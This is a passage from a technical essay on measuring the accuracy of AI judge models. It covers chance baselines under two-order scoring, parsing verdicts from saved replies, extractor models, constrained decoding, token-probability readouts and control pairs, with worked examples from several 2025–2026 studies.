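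A judge that guesses A or B with equal probability, independently in each order, has a ½ × ½ = 25% chance of picking the correct answer both times and earning the point. More generally, if it picks the first answer with probability q, its expected score is q(1 − q), which is at most 25% and falls to zero if it always picks the first answer. A judge that chooses at random among A, B and tie scores 33.3%, because three of the nine possible combinations earn the point. The chance level is 50% only for a judge that arbitrarily prefers one of the two answers and still picks it when they change places.

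Tan and colleagues compare all their judges with a baseline of 50% and conclude that most of the models specially trained as judges did significantly worse than random guessing. Against the lower baseline of 25%, however, JudgeLM-7B's 25.1% matches independent guessing, and Prometheus2-7B's 34.9% is clearly above it. PandaLM's 13.1% is still too low for guessing with equal odds, but a judge that ignored the answers and picked the same position 84% of the time would score about the same. We can't tell from the score alone whether PandaLM did this, declared too many ties or often gave no readable verdict.

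The same correction applies to strong judges. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt, a result Tan and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. If it never declared a tie, its accuracy averaged over the two orders was at least 50.9%, and could have been as high as 75.4% if it lost points only by contradicting itself. The rule is reasonable, because a judge that changes its verdict when the answers swap places is not reliable, but its scores shouldn't be compared with averages over two orders. They also aren't quite comparable with the scores of the reward models in the same study, which grade each answer separately and so cannot contradict themselves in this way.

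Majority voting can also lower a score, because it reinforces whichever verdict a judge gives most often. If a judge is right 42% of the time on every pair and its runs are independent, the majority of five verdicts is right only 35% of the time. Some loss is therefore to be expected on pairs that models usually get wrong, although Li and colleagues were surprised that Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points and Molmo-72B lost 2.6 points with five runs instead of one.

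### Telling the causes apart

Four measurements distinguish most of these cases: the readable rate, how often the judge gives each verdict, how often it prefers the same answer in both orders, and its accuracy on pairs not selected for difficulty. The table assumes balanced labels.

| Cause of the low score | Readable rate | Verdicts | Same answer preferred in both orders | Accuracy on unfiltered pairs |
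|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-format failure | Low | Few to count | Unknown for most pairs | Also low with the same prompt and parser |
| Pairs selected for models' errors | High | A and B both common | Usually well above 50% | Clearly above chance |
| Always the same letter | High | Nearly all A or nearly all B | Near 0% | About 50% over both orders |
| Always a tie | High | Nearly all ties | Never prefers either | Equal to the share of ties in the labels |
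| Preference for length or detail | High | A and B both common | Well above 50% | Depends on how often such answers are better |
| Guessing under a strict two-order rule | High | A and B both common | Near 50% | About 25% by the same rule, 50% in a single order |

Pair selection and a preference for detail are the hardest to separate, because choosing pairs based on models' errors tends to favor those on which a shared preference misleads the models. Varying the share of pairs in which the more detailed answer is wrong, as Zou and colleagues did, would show how much of the low score comes from the preference. Control pairs with an obvious answer would be another check.

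Gemma-3-12B's published results rule out several rows. It followed the required format almost perfectly, and always answering with the same letter, or guessing, would have scored about 50%. It misjudged many pairs in both orders but did better than chance on two sets that had not gone through the filter. The most likely explanation is that Gemma is a mediocre judge, right on somewhat under 60% of ordinary pairs, and that VL-RewardBench contains unusually many pairs that mislead models like it.

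## Recovering verdicts from answers already collected

When many of a judge's replies are unreadable, which was not the case for Gemma-3-12B, the easiest test is to run a better parser on the saved replies. This requires the full text of every reply, so a results file that records only "A", "B" or "invalid" for each pair is not enough.

Regrading saved answers takes much less time than generating them. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested whether two small models abandon correct answers when a user objects. Producing the conversations took hours, but a third model could regrade them all in minutes, so grading errors could be fixed without generating any conversation again. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on medical exam questions and logged every full response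 so that they could also regrade without regenerating.

Rereading the saved answers also isolates the parser's effect on the score, because the judge's text stays the same, whereas a new prompt may change what the judge decides. The score from rereading isn't necessarily more accurate, because a looser parser can find verdicts that the judge never gave.

### Six rules, tried in order

Laddha and colleagues use a tolerant parser for judges that label a single solution "correct" or "incorrect". It tries six rules and stops at the first one that matches:

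1. One of the two words appears in a LaTeX box, as in `\boxed{CORRECT}`.
2. One of them appears in bold, as in `**CORRECT**`.
3. One of them follows a label, such as "verdict:" or "the answer is".
4. The reply, or its first line, starts with one of them.
5. One of them completes a set phrase, such as "the solution is ..." or "I conclude this is ...".
6. One of them appears anywhere in the text.

If a rule matches several times, the last match counts, on the assumption that a judge's final statement is its decision. If no rule matches, the verdict is "Undefined". Which rules matter most depends on the prompt. The last three rules found most of the verdicts when judges could write only 10 tokens, while the first rule found most of them when judges had 8,192 tokens and a request for a boxed verdict.

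Suppose a judge is checking answers to the question about umbrella sales, whose correct answer is February. The table shows how the parser would read three made-up replies.

| Judge's reply | Matching rule | Parser's reading | Judge's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `The answer says February, and that bar is the tallest. **CORRECT**` | 2 | Correct | Correct |
| `This looked incorrect until I compared the bars. Verdict: correct` | 3 | Correct | Correct |
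| `The answer says January, but February is taller. I can't call that correct.` | 6 | Correct | Incorrect |

The second reply is read correctly because of the order of the rules. A search for the first keyword would have misread it. The third reply reaches the last rule, which matches "correct" and ignores "can't". The same rule would find a verdict in a reply that broke off after "A correct answer must name the tallest bar", before the judge had given one.

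A last-resort rule is even riskier in pairwise judging. In "Answer A reads the tallest bar correctly, while answer B names the wrong month", the last label is B, but the judge clearly prefers A. If a judge usually discusses A before B, a rule that takes the last label will return B for most replies that have no verdict. With balanced reference labels, about half of these invented verdicts will be correct, so the rule alone could raise a judge's score from zero to nearly 50%.

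*What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), a study of models that check claims against evidence, tests a more cautious parser. It accepts variations on the requested labels only when they are unambiguous. Empty replies and those with conflicting labels, negation, signs of uncertainty or questions remain invalid. The parser does not use the correct answer, and invalid replies still count in the total. These rules would make "I can't call that correct" invalid, which would lose a real verdict but avoid recording it as the opposite one.

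Researchers can measure how much their results depend on a last-resort parsing rule by removing it. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) does this for debates among copies of the same model, classifying each debate by whether the majority answer was right before and after it. The usual parser falls back on the last valid letter in a reply. Without that rule, the parser could classify only 957 of 1,620 debates, and 55 of those (5.75%) changed category. The rule thus made little difference in the debates that could be classified without it. The other 663, mostly long debates from a Qwen model, depend on the rule most, but this test can't measure its effect on them.

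### Mistakes in real parsers

Simple parsing rules can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The exam questions used by Felizzi and colleagues were in Italian and had options A to E. The Italian word for "is", *è*, is often typed as *e'*, so a simple pattern can mistake the *e'* in "la risposta corretta e' (D)" ("the correct answer is (D)") for a choice of option E. Their parser avoids this error by requiring a character other than a letter or digit after the option and by taking the last match. In this sentence, the last-match rule is probably what prevents the error, since the apostrophe satisfies the other requirement. Similarly, when a pairwise judge answers in English, a careless pattern could count "A better answer would mention the total" as a vote for A.

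Felizzi and colleagues also needed to detect answers that described the image as blank. A pattern that required the key words to be adjacent missed five of six real phrasings.

Aamir and Bin Adil found a worse error in an early version of their own grading program. It searched each grade for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program counted every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT" and reported 190 correct answers and none incorrect. Every grade was readable, so counting format failures would not have revealed the error. They noticed it because a model with 1.5 billion parameters could not plausibly have answered every trivia question correctly at first, and they had already read some of its wrong answers. They fixed the program by matching whole words and testing for "INCORRECT" first.

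Searching a reply for the right answer can be just as misleading. "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains "Mars", so a word search counts the model as having kept its original answer. Aamir and Bin Adil compared word search with a model that graded only the final answer. The two disagreed on 134 of 772 conversations for one small model and 170 of 792 for the other. The word search underestimated how often the models gave in by about 18 and 24 percentage points, respectively.

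Parser errors can also change rankings, because they affect some models far more than others. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, the parser recognized a verdict only immediately after a colon, but Ministral-3-8B often put its verdict in bold. The asterisks made the parser miss 14.1% of that model's verdicts. A parser that allowed for the asterisks missed 0.5%, and the model's score on pairs rose from 8.3% to 11.4%. For three other models, the same fix changed the score by less than a percentage point.

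*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports even larger differences for text questions. Its pattern-based parser failed on 66% to 99% of replies from the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM, depending on the test, but on no more than 12% from the two larger EuroLLM models. Small size alone can't explain the high failure rates, because the parser failed on at most 14.5% of replies from Gemma-3-1B. The rates don't show how many of the rejected replies contained an answer.

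A strong judge using a simple format may leave almost nothing to recover. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) parsed all 486,620 replies from its judge again, and fewer than 0.01% needed a tolerant parsing rule. This rules out unreadable verdicts as an explanation for the scores.

### Using a second model to find the answer

A language model can extract an answer from phrasing that no pattern anticipated, but it may also invent an answer or correct a mistake. In *MedVision*, Yao, Zong and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure to prevent this. Their benchmark tests how well vision-language models measure things in medical images, such as a tumour's length and width in millimetres, and doesn't involve judging. The original parser accepted numbers only between a pair of answer tags, so it rejected a measurement written as "Answer: 408.2, 326.4".

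The new procedure handles each reply as follows:

1. The original parser looks for the required numbers, two in the case of a tumour. If it finds them, they are final.
2. A second model, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, reads the reply. It sees neither the image nor the correct answer, so it can't favour accurate measurements. It either reports that the reply states no answer, or returns the numbers and quotes the sentence that contains them.
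3. If the original parser found nothing, a program checks that the quoted sentence really occurs in the reply. It then takes the numbers from the reply itself and accepts them if they match those that Gemma returned.
4. If the quotation or the numbers fail this check, the program records the reply as "undetermined", which counts as unreadable.

Gemma also reads the replies that the original parser could handle. Its readings cannot change those results, but the researchers can use them to measure how often the two methods agree. They also store the quoted sentence with every recovered answer so that a person can check it.

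According to *LLM-judge output parsing*, a page in the MedVision benchmark's documentation, the procedure raised the share of readable replies from Llama-3.2-11B on tumours and other lesions from 14.5% to 97.9%. Across all 18 models, the share rose from 77.0% to 89.7%. Larger models had format problems too. The original parser had rejected 90.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's replies on angles and distances.

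Llama's readable measurements were usually wrong. In the revised paper, whose figures differ slightly from those in the documentation, Yao and colleagues could read 98.3% of Llama's replies about tumours and lesions. Only 0.7% of all its replies gave measurements within 10% of the correct values, and the average error was 329%. On an earlier MedVision results page, 25.3% of the replies were readable and 0.4% were within 10%, so the readable share had almost quadrupled while the accurate share had grown by only 0.3 percentage points.

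This comparison is rough, because the two sets of results probably differ in more than the parser. For MedGemma-27B, the accurate share fell from 0.7% to 0.5%, which could not happen if the procedure only added answers. Still, the latest figures leave little doubt that the Llama answers previously lost to formatting were mostly poor measurements.

Some replies contain no answer to recover. After the second reading, only 57.0% of MedGemma-27B's replies about tumours and lesions were readable. According to the documentation, a model with so few readable replies may have run out of tokens. In a small test of commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up the 16,000-token limit on reasoning in about 20% of its replies, which came back empty or cut off.

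Reading replies with a second model also takes more computation than matching patterns. According to MedVision's *Parsing and summarizing results*, the original parser runs on a CPU. Gemma took about 13 hours on two high-end GPUs to read nearly 500,000 replies. Its output also varies from run to run, even with the same hardware and settings, so MedVision recommends publishing the saved output instead of expecting others to reproduce it.

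The quotation check would be weaker in pairwise judging. A number such as 408.2 rarely appears in a reply by chance, but both answer labels appear in almost every comparison. A pairwise version should therefore require the quoted sentence to state a choice, and extract the label from it with a fixed rule. Even then, the second model might quote a choice that the judge later withdrew.

### When extractors disagree

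The September 2026 study of models that look for security flaws gives reason for caution about this method. Each tested model had to begin its reply with a verdict line and then explain its decision. The researchers had three other models (Llama-3.3-70B, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B) extract the verdict from each full reply. Where a verdict line existed, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B each matched it in 99.9% of replies for the median tested model, and gpt-oss-120b matched it in 96.8%. Using an extractor instead of the parser changed a model's score on pairs by a median of 0.1 percentage points.

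For individual models, however, the change ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. The clearest case is a modified version of gpt-oss-20b. To get credit for a pair, it had to give different verdicts on the two items, but its verdict lines were the same in 99% of pairs, so it scored 0.6%. The extractors' verdicts matched those lines in only 63% to 66% of replies and raised the score to between 16% and 18%, evidently because the rest of the text often supported a different verdict. The verdict line better predicts what a program will receive from the model, but in a case like this it is a poor guide to the model's reasoning.

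Scores also depended on the extractor. The Qwen3.6 models lost 6 to 11 points when gpt-oss-120b read their replies, but at most 3 points with either of the other two extractors. Recovered scores should therefore be checked with a second extractor, especially if the first often contradicts verdicts that a simple parser can read.

The prompt probably explains why the extractors assigned a verdict to nearly every reply that had no verdict line. It asked whether the analysis concluded that the code had a flaw and allowed only "true" or "false", so the extractors had no permitted way to report a missing verdict. In a related test, Grok 4.3 returned "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty outputs. This answer was defensible because an empty text does not conclude that there is a flaw, but the tested model had given no verdict. MedVision's procedure avoids this problem by letting the second model report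 that a reply states no answer.

An extractor can also favour a particular style of writing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how well several systems interpreted British traffic signs. They first used a language model to decide whether each free-form description matched the right type of sign. The system that ranked first for the quality of its descriptions came third for identifying signs. They concluded that this extractor matched short descriptions to the right label more readily than long ones. If the same happened with pairwise judges, the extractor would miss more verdicts from judges that wrote long explanations than from terse ones.

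### What a changed score proves

Judge X from the earlier example returned 300 readable verdicts on 1,000 pairs, and 240 of them were correct. Suppose a better parser recovers another 500 verdicts from the judge's saved replies, and 300 of those verdicts are correct.

| | Original parser | Better parser |
|---|---|---|
| Readable verdicts | 300 | 800 |
| Correct verdicts | 240 | 540 |
| Accuracy over all pairs | 24% | 54% |
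| Accuracy on readable verdicts | 80% | 67.5% |
| Worst-case range | 24–94% | 54–74% |

If the recovered verdicts are genuine, the original parser missed 500 decisions that the judge had stated. Only 60% of the recovered verdicts are correct, so the first 300 were not typical, and their accuracy overstated how well X judges. Detecting this required reading the other replies.

The accuracy of the recovered verdicts matters as much as their number. If a judge's score rises from zero to 50% on balanced pairs without ties, the zero was a parsing problem, but the new score is no better than guessing. The score alone doesn't show whether the judge guessed or the parser extracted verdicts the judge never gave.

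If a model still scores zero under tolerant parsing, as PaliGemma and ChartGemma did in the chart study, this suggests that its replies contain no verdicts. The model may still be able to compare the answers, but a reply without a verdict gives no evidence of which answer it would have chosen. Testing this requires new replies, for example through constrained decoding, which forces the output into a permitted format.

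### Checking the parser by hand

To find out how often a tolerant parser is wrong, researchers have to compare its results with human readings of the same replies. They should first divide the replies into those the strict parser could read, those only the tolerant parser could read, and those neither could read, and then draw a random sample from each group. A single sample from all the replies would often contain too few recovered verdicts. If the tolerant parser recovered only 1% of the replies, a sample of 100 would contain about one.

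Two people should label each sampled reply as A, B, tie or no verdict, without seeing the image, the question, the candidate answers, the reference label or the parser's reading. A third person can settle disagreements.

A false recovery is a verdict that the tolerant parser extracts from an answer in which people see no verdict or a different one. The false recovery rate is the share of recovered verdicts in the sample that are false. Suppose people check 100 of Judge X's 500 recovered verdicts and find 6 false recoveries. The estimated rate is 6%, or about 30 of the 500, which could change X's accuracy over all 1,000 pairs by at most 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 13%, so the effect could be as large as 6 or 7 points. If the check found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, since the upper limit of the interval is then roughly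 3 divided by the sample size.

When a judge has scored zero, the replies to check are those that neither parser could read, because they show how many verdicts are still being missed. If people find no verdict in a random sample of 100 such replies, probably no more than about 3% of the whole group contain one.

Replies that the strict parser could read are also worth checking. In their pilot test, Aamir and Bin Adil read by hand every conversation in which the grader reported a withdrawn or unclear answer. Such a check would not have exposed their "INCORRECT" error, which was among 190 grades that looked ordinary. The totals exposed it, so a good first step is to look for a verdict that never occurs or an accuracy that the model could not plausibly reach.

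The audit should use different replies from those used to write the parser's rules, because a pattern will work on phrasing its author has already seen. Each judge also needs its own audit. A parser tested only on models that write their verdicts in plain text could miss one in seven verdicts from a model that puts them in bold.

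## Asking for the verdict in a different way

When a judge's saved replies contain no verdict, as seems to be true for PaliGemma and ChartGemma, the only way to find out which answers it prefers is to run it again. The new run has to change the prompt, the way the program picks tokens, or the model itself. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, count any such change as a new judge. A good score on a rerun therefore doesn't correct the old score, but it can show that the model was able to compare the answers, as long as the change didn't teach it how.

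A higher readable rate shows this only if accuracy, averaged over both orders of the answers, is also clearly above chance.

### Blocking tokens that break the format

Constrained decoding leaves the prompt and the model's parameters alone and changes only how the program picks tokens. At each step, the program works out which tokens the required format allows, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula, which for a single token s is:

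P<sub>C</sub>(s) = P(s) / Z if the format allows s, and 0 if it does not

P(s) is the model's own probability for the token s given the text so far, and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens.

Suppose the judge of the umbrella question would start its reply with "Answer" 70% of the time, "The" 25% of the time and an opening brace 5% of the time. JSON requires the brace, so the program blocks the other two and the brace becomes certain. The program forces the field name in the same way. At the verdict, the model might give "A" a probability of 3%, "B" 1% and other words 96%. Once the program blocks the other words, A has 3/(3 + 1) = 75% and B has 25%. The judge then returns a readable verdict even if it would otherwise have written something else.

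*Pinned and Still Unstable*, the September 2026 study of text judges, used this method with the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the prompt asked for a verdict in ordinary text, the parser could not read about 24% of the replies. The failure rate fell to about 0% under a schema (a formal description of the required fields) that asked for an explanation followed by A, B or tie. Most failures had come from repetition loops that ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens, probably because the model's reasoning budget was at its minimum. The schema seems to have steered the model away from these loops, but the study did not isolate how, and a model could still repeat itself inside the explanation field. For a judge such as PaliGemma, it would be safer to leave out that field or limit its length.

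### Whether the constraint harms the answer

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that forcing small text models to write valid JSON can make their answers worse. Ray tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple arithmetic, logic and similar tasks, and compared requesting JSON in the prompt with enforcing it through a schema.

| | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
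| Valid JSON | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer, even if the JSON is invalid | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer that a program can use | 12.0% | 11.0% |

The last row is the equivalent of accuracy over all pairs, and it barely changed because the models lost about as many correct answers as the schema made readable. This row is an average, and the individual models moved in opposite directions. Usable correct answers fell by 12.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 6.1 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, so they must have risen by about 16 for SmolLM2-1.7B. SmolLM2 had the most trouble with JSON when the schema was off, which makes it the closest of the three to the judges discussed here.

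Ray's most striking result came from a task in which Qwen2.5-1.5B turned a request for a meeting into a calendar entry. Every entry was valid JSON whether the schema was on or off, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when it was on. Almost all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that people usually blame constraints for the effects of differences in the prompt or the output format. They prove that masking cannot lower the expected accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning and the required format stay the same. The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer and that unreadable answers count as wrong. Masking then divides the original probability of the correct answer by the product of the Z values at each step. Since no Z is greater than 1, that probability cannot fall.

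Their experiments with models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters are consistent with this. On a task that involved joining the last letters of several names, Qwen3-1.7B scored 45.4% when it had to reason inside a JSON field. When it reasoned in free text and a larger model then put its answer into JSON, the score was 67.3% without a constraint and 68.9% with one. The score depended far more on where the model reasoned than on the masking.

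If the proof is right, masking alone can't explain Ray's calendar result. The entries were already valid without the schema, so a constraint that accepted the same text would have blocked almost nothing. Either the schema excluded entries that the validity check accepted, perhaps because of their spacing or the order of their fields, or something else differed between the two conditions.

This suggests using constrained decoding on a judge with the same prompt, a temperature of 0, and a constraint that accepts every reply the parser accepts. Replies that were already readable should stay the same, apart from small variations between runs, and only the unreadable pairs should get new verdicts. The accuracy of those new verdicts is an estimate of u, the unknown accuracy behind the worst-case bounds. If Judge X from the earlier examples were right on 420 of its 700 unreadable pairs, u would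 be 60%, and the judge's accuracy over all 1,000 pairs would be 66%.

A forced verdict may still be arbitrary. A model with no preference has to write A or B anyway, and nothing in the output distinguishes this from a real decision. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) traces the distortion to the probability the model gives to valid continuations, which was only 4% at the verdict in the umbrella example. It proposes letting the model write a free draft before applying the constraint. On maths word problems, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's share of answers that were both correct and valid from 15.24% to 39.0%. Ray also recommends letting the model reason freely and constraining only the end.

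Accuracy near chance is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may be unable to compare the answers or may need to write something before it can compare them. The test can also be slow. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that constrained-decoding methods took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as plain generation, although the difference in Ray's calendar task was only 0.06 seconds per request.

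### Comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B"

A researcher who runs the model locally can skip the written reply. After reading the prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and these probabilities show whether it leans towards A or B. *SAGE* (2026), a test of whether images match the meaning of a word, compares "yes" and "no" in this way for open vision-language models. For a pairwise judge, the same formula is:

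P(A) = m<sub>A</sub> / (m<sub>A</sub> + m<sub>B</sub>)

Here m<sub>A</sub> is the total probability of the tokens that stand for A, such as the letter with and without a leading space, and m<sub>B</sub> is the same for B. This amounts to constrained decoding of a single token, but it gives a degree of preference instead of only a letter.

The degree of preference helps when a judge has a strong position bias. To score one answer, we average its probability over the two orders:

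S = ½ × [P(A) when the answer is in position A + P(B) when it is in position B]

In the umbrella example, the correct answer is February, and the probabilities might be as follows.

| Position of the February answer | m<sub>A</sub> | m<sub>B</sub> | Probability of February |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.02 | 75.0% |
| B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 37.5% |
| Average | | | 56.25% |

The judge assigns A the higher probability in both orders, so its written verdicts would contradict each other. But A's probability is higher when A is the February answer, so averaging over the two orders shows a slight preference for the correct answer. If the prompt allows ties, the formula's denominator needs a third term for the tokens that begin "Tie".

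These probabilities don't always match what the judge would write. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. The reply may start with other words, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a letter that isn't the answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) measured both problems in text judges. On up to 49% of pairs, the first token was not a verdict. Where it looked like a verdict, it differed from the judge's conclusion on up to 5.5% of pairs. Changing two characters in the answer format moved the share of first tokens that were verdicts by 17 percentage points.

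Prefilling reduces the problem. The researcher writes the start of the reply, such as "The better answer is", and reads the model's probabilities for the letter that has to come next. With a JSON prompt, the prefilled text can run up to the quotation mark that opens the value of "winner".

The position matters even more when the prompt asks for reasoning. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice science questions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

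| How they obtained the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Letter probabilities straight after the question | 80.76% |
| Letter probabilities after "Let me think step by step." | 45.48% |
| Written reasoning after the same sentence, then a parser | 75.24% |

After the added sentence, the model was about to explain rather than answer, and the comparison of letters picked the first option 94% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the same problem on questions with images. With only two options, as in pairwise judging, its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 58.2%, and it picked A 86.3% of the time. A researcher who saw only the 58.2% and 86.3% figures would probably diagnose weak judgment and a strong position bias.

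The effect varied by model and question set. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3 points, and on one set of questions the added sentence raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy. Li and colleagues also found that endings such as "Answer:" worked well with letter probabilities.

A forced choice can be accurate even when the valid letters have a very low total probability. In their measurements on questions with images, even without the reasoning sentence, the valid letters together had a probability of only about two in 100 million, yet the more probable letter was right 83.49% of the time. A low total is still a reason to check the accuracy.

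If a judge that scored zero performs well above chance on this test, it had information about which answer was better but did not put it into a readable reply. Accuracy near chance may mean only that the researcher read the probabilities at the wrong point.

### Simpler requests and familiar templates

Even with the same model and pairs, a simpler prompt may change how the model judges as well as how it formats its reply, so it is best to change one feature of the prompt at a time.

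The most obvious simplification is to ask for one verdict per prompt, because some chart judges did very badly when they had to return two. Another is to drop the requirement for pure JSON. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested whether text judges complied with four output formats, but not whether their verdicts were right. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put a verdict in double square brackets and included the requested JSON object somewhere in the reply. Few of them consistently returned the JSON with nothing around it. Results were also inconsistent when the verdict had to come at the end. The test used only 15 inputs, but it suggests trying a bracketed verdict before anything more complicated.

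Asking for a single letter makes the format even simpler, but the judge then can't write out its reasoning. Dropping the explanation slightly lowered accuracy in the multilingual benchmark.

A worked example in the prompt can show a model what the reply should look like. Nguyen and colleagues found that such examples helped models follow a pattern but did little to improve their reasoning. When judging, a small model may copy the verdict from the example. Two examples, one with A as the winner and one with B, make this copying easier to detect, because the researcher can swap their order and see whether the verdicts change. A model may also copy an unfilled template, which is why Mikhailov and colleagues reject replies such as "A/B/Tie".

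Models trained as judges may need the template they saw in training. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 vision-language judges with one criterion per prompt, and adapted the prompt for each specialised judge to the format in that judge's original code. LLaVA-Critic-7B had scored 0% when a chart prompt asked for two verdicts in an array. In *Multi-Crit*, it scored 45.7% on open-ended tasks and 47.2% on reasoning tasks. It evidently returned many readable verdicts, but these scores are no sign of good judgment. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the model it came from, scored 50.6% and 44.7%.

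Those scores are hard to compare with 50% because Xiong and colleagues removed the pairs on which three strong judges agreed, leaving the more difficult ones. The scores also don't isolate the effect of the template, which would require running LLaVA-Critic on the same pairs with a generic prompt.

PaliGemma and ChartGemma also have familiar formats, even though neither was trained to judge. A prompt for PaliGemma could start with "answer en", contain no line breaks, and ask, "Which month had the highest sales, A: February or B: January?" ChartGemma was trained to decide whether a chart supports a statement, so a researcher could give it each answer separately and choose the one it labels as supported. This could show whether the model can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, but it would no longer be pairwise judging and wouldn't work for qualities such as informativeness.

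If a simpler request produces accurate verdicts, the original prompt was the problem. If the verdicts are readable but no more accurate than chance, format was a problem but probably not the only one. If the output still contains no verdict, a useful next check is whether the model can write one at all.

### Controls with a known answer

The simplest check is to tell the model what to write: "Return the JSON object with B as the winner." The prompt should keep the image, the question and both answers, so that it is as long and complicated as a real judging prompt, and should name A in half of the requests and B in the other half. A model that fails this test can't produce the required format under these conditions, so its failure on the real task can't be used to assess its judgment. If the model fails this test but succeeds when the image and answers are removed, the length or content of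 the prompt is probably the cause.

A model that passes can follow the format when it has nothing to decide. The next control is a pair with an obvious winner, such as "February, with 55 umbrellas" against "The chart shows the population of France". A judge that gets such pairs right in both orders can compare two answers and report the result. But the second answer is bad enough to reject without looking at the chart, so this pair tests only whether the judge can handle text. To test vision as well, both answers should be plausible and the difference should be easy to see in the image, as it is between the February and January bars.

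Controls can also vary in difficulty. Usami and colleagues wrote text answers that met different numbers of requirements, up to five, and measured how often judges chose the answer that met more. Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in 61% of comparisons when the answers differed by one requirement and in 100% when they differed by five, so testing it only on the easiest pairs would have hidden its errors on harder ones.

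The same study used pairs of identical answers. If ties are allowed, the correct verdict on such a pair is a tie, and the researchers call any other preference "dark current", after the signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. They set separate thresholds for three measurements:

- No more than 1% of replies may be invalid.
- The rate of preferences between identical answers must be below 5%, judged by the upper end of a confidence interval.
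- The judge must choose the better of two different answers at least 75% of the time, judged by the lower end of an interval.

The results below come from the same 102 text questions. The neutral and strict rubrics are two versions of the judging instructions.

| Judge and rubric | Invalid replies | Preferences between identical answers | Better answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 306 | 0 of 102 | 82.4% |
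| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 1 of 306 | 0 of 102 | 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 0 of 306 | 2 of 102 | 89.2% |
| Devstral Small 2, both | 211 of 612 | not reported | not reported |

Only the top row meets all three thresholds. With the strict rubric, Qwen2.5-32B declared a tie in 67 of 204 comparisons between different answers, compared with 1 under the neutral rubric. A judge that always declares a tie would pass the test on identical answers, so that test is useless without the one on different answers. The gpt-oss judge stated a preference in two of 102 pairs, and it missed the second threshold because that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%.

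Devstral Small 2 put its JSON inside Markdown code fences in 211 replies. Usami and colleagues withheld all of its accuracy figures, rather than reporting a low accuracy, because the judge had failed the test for valid output. A parser that ignores code fences might well have recovered the verdicts.

Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary text but chose a winner in all 80 pairs of empty or blank answers. Pooling the two kinds of identical pair would have suggested that it invents preferences two thirds of the time. If the prompt doesn't allow ties, the judge has to pick a letter, so identical pairs can only measure position bias.

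### Training the judge to use the format

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so a good score afterwards may reflect what the training taught. For example, fine-tuning by Laskar and colleagues raised PaliGemma's score on VisText from 0% to 55.9% and its format adherence from 0% to 77.0%. If the parser could read exactly the replies that followed the format, the tuned model was right in about 73% of its readable verdicts.

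This is good evidence that PaliGemma can become a judge, but not that it could already judge, because the examples taught both judging and the format. The new format may have revealed some existing ability to compare answers, or PaliGemma may have learned to compare them from the examples.

Training the model on the format with random labels would be a cleaner test. Each example would contain a chart, a question, two answers and a JSON verdict of A or B chosen by coin flip, with no explanation. If the tuned model scored well above chance on new pairs, its ability to compare answers could not have come from the labels.

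Random labels, however, may teach the model that the verdict has nothing to do with the answers, and a score near chance would then prove little. A researcher can avoid this by leaving the letter out of the training objective. The model then learns to write the braces, the quotation marks and the field name, but training neither rewards nor penalises its choice of letter. Comparing this model with a second copy, tuned on the same pairs with real labels, would show how much judging ability the labels add.

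Tuning Qwen2-VL-2B to make ChartJudge-2B raised both its accuracy and its bias. Its accuracy on the L2/L3 captions of VisText rose from 3.0% to 52.3%, which fits the theory that many of its earlier replies were unreadable. On 896 OpenCQA samples that two experts had marked as complex, its accuracy rose from 54.5% to 63.3%. Its average bias, which combines position and length bias, rose from 63.5% to 79.5%.

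Accuracy on molecule descriptions fell from 80.26% before tuning to 49.53% afterwards. This drop may not reflect a lost ability, because both figures could arise without any ability to judge molecules. Interpreting them requires knowing the balance of the labels. Each pair contained one answer from Claude-3-Haiku and one from Gemini-1.5-Flash, and GPT-4o supplied the labels. If GPT-4o preferred the same model's answers 80% of the time, and those answers always came first, a judge that always picked the first answer would score 80%, and one that picked each position equally often would score 50%.

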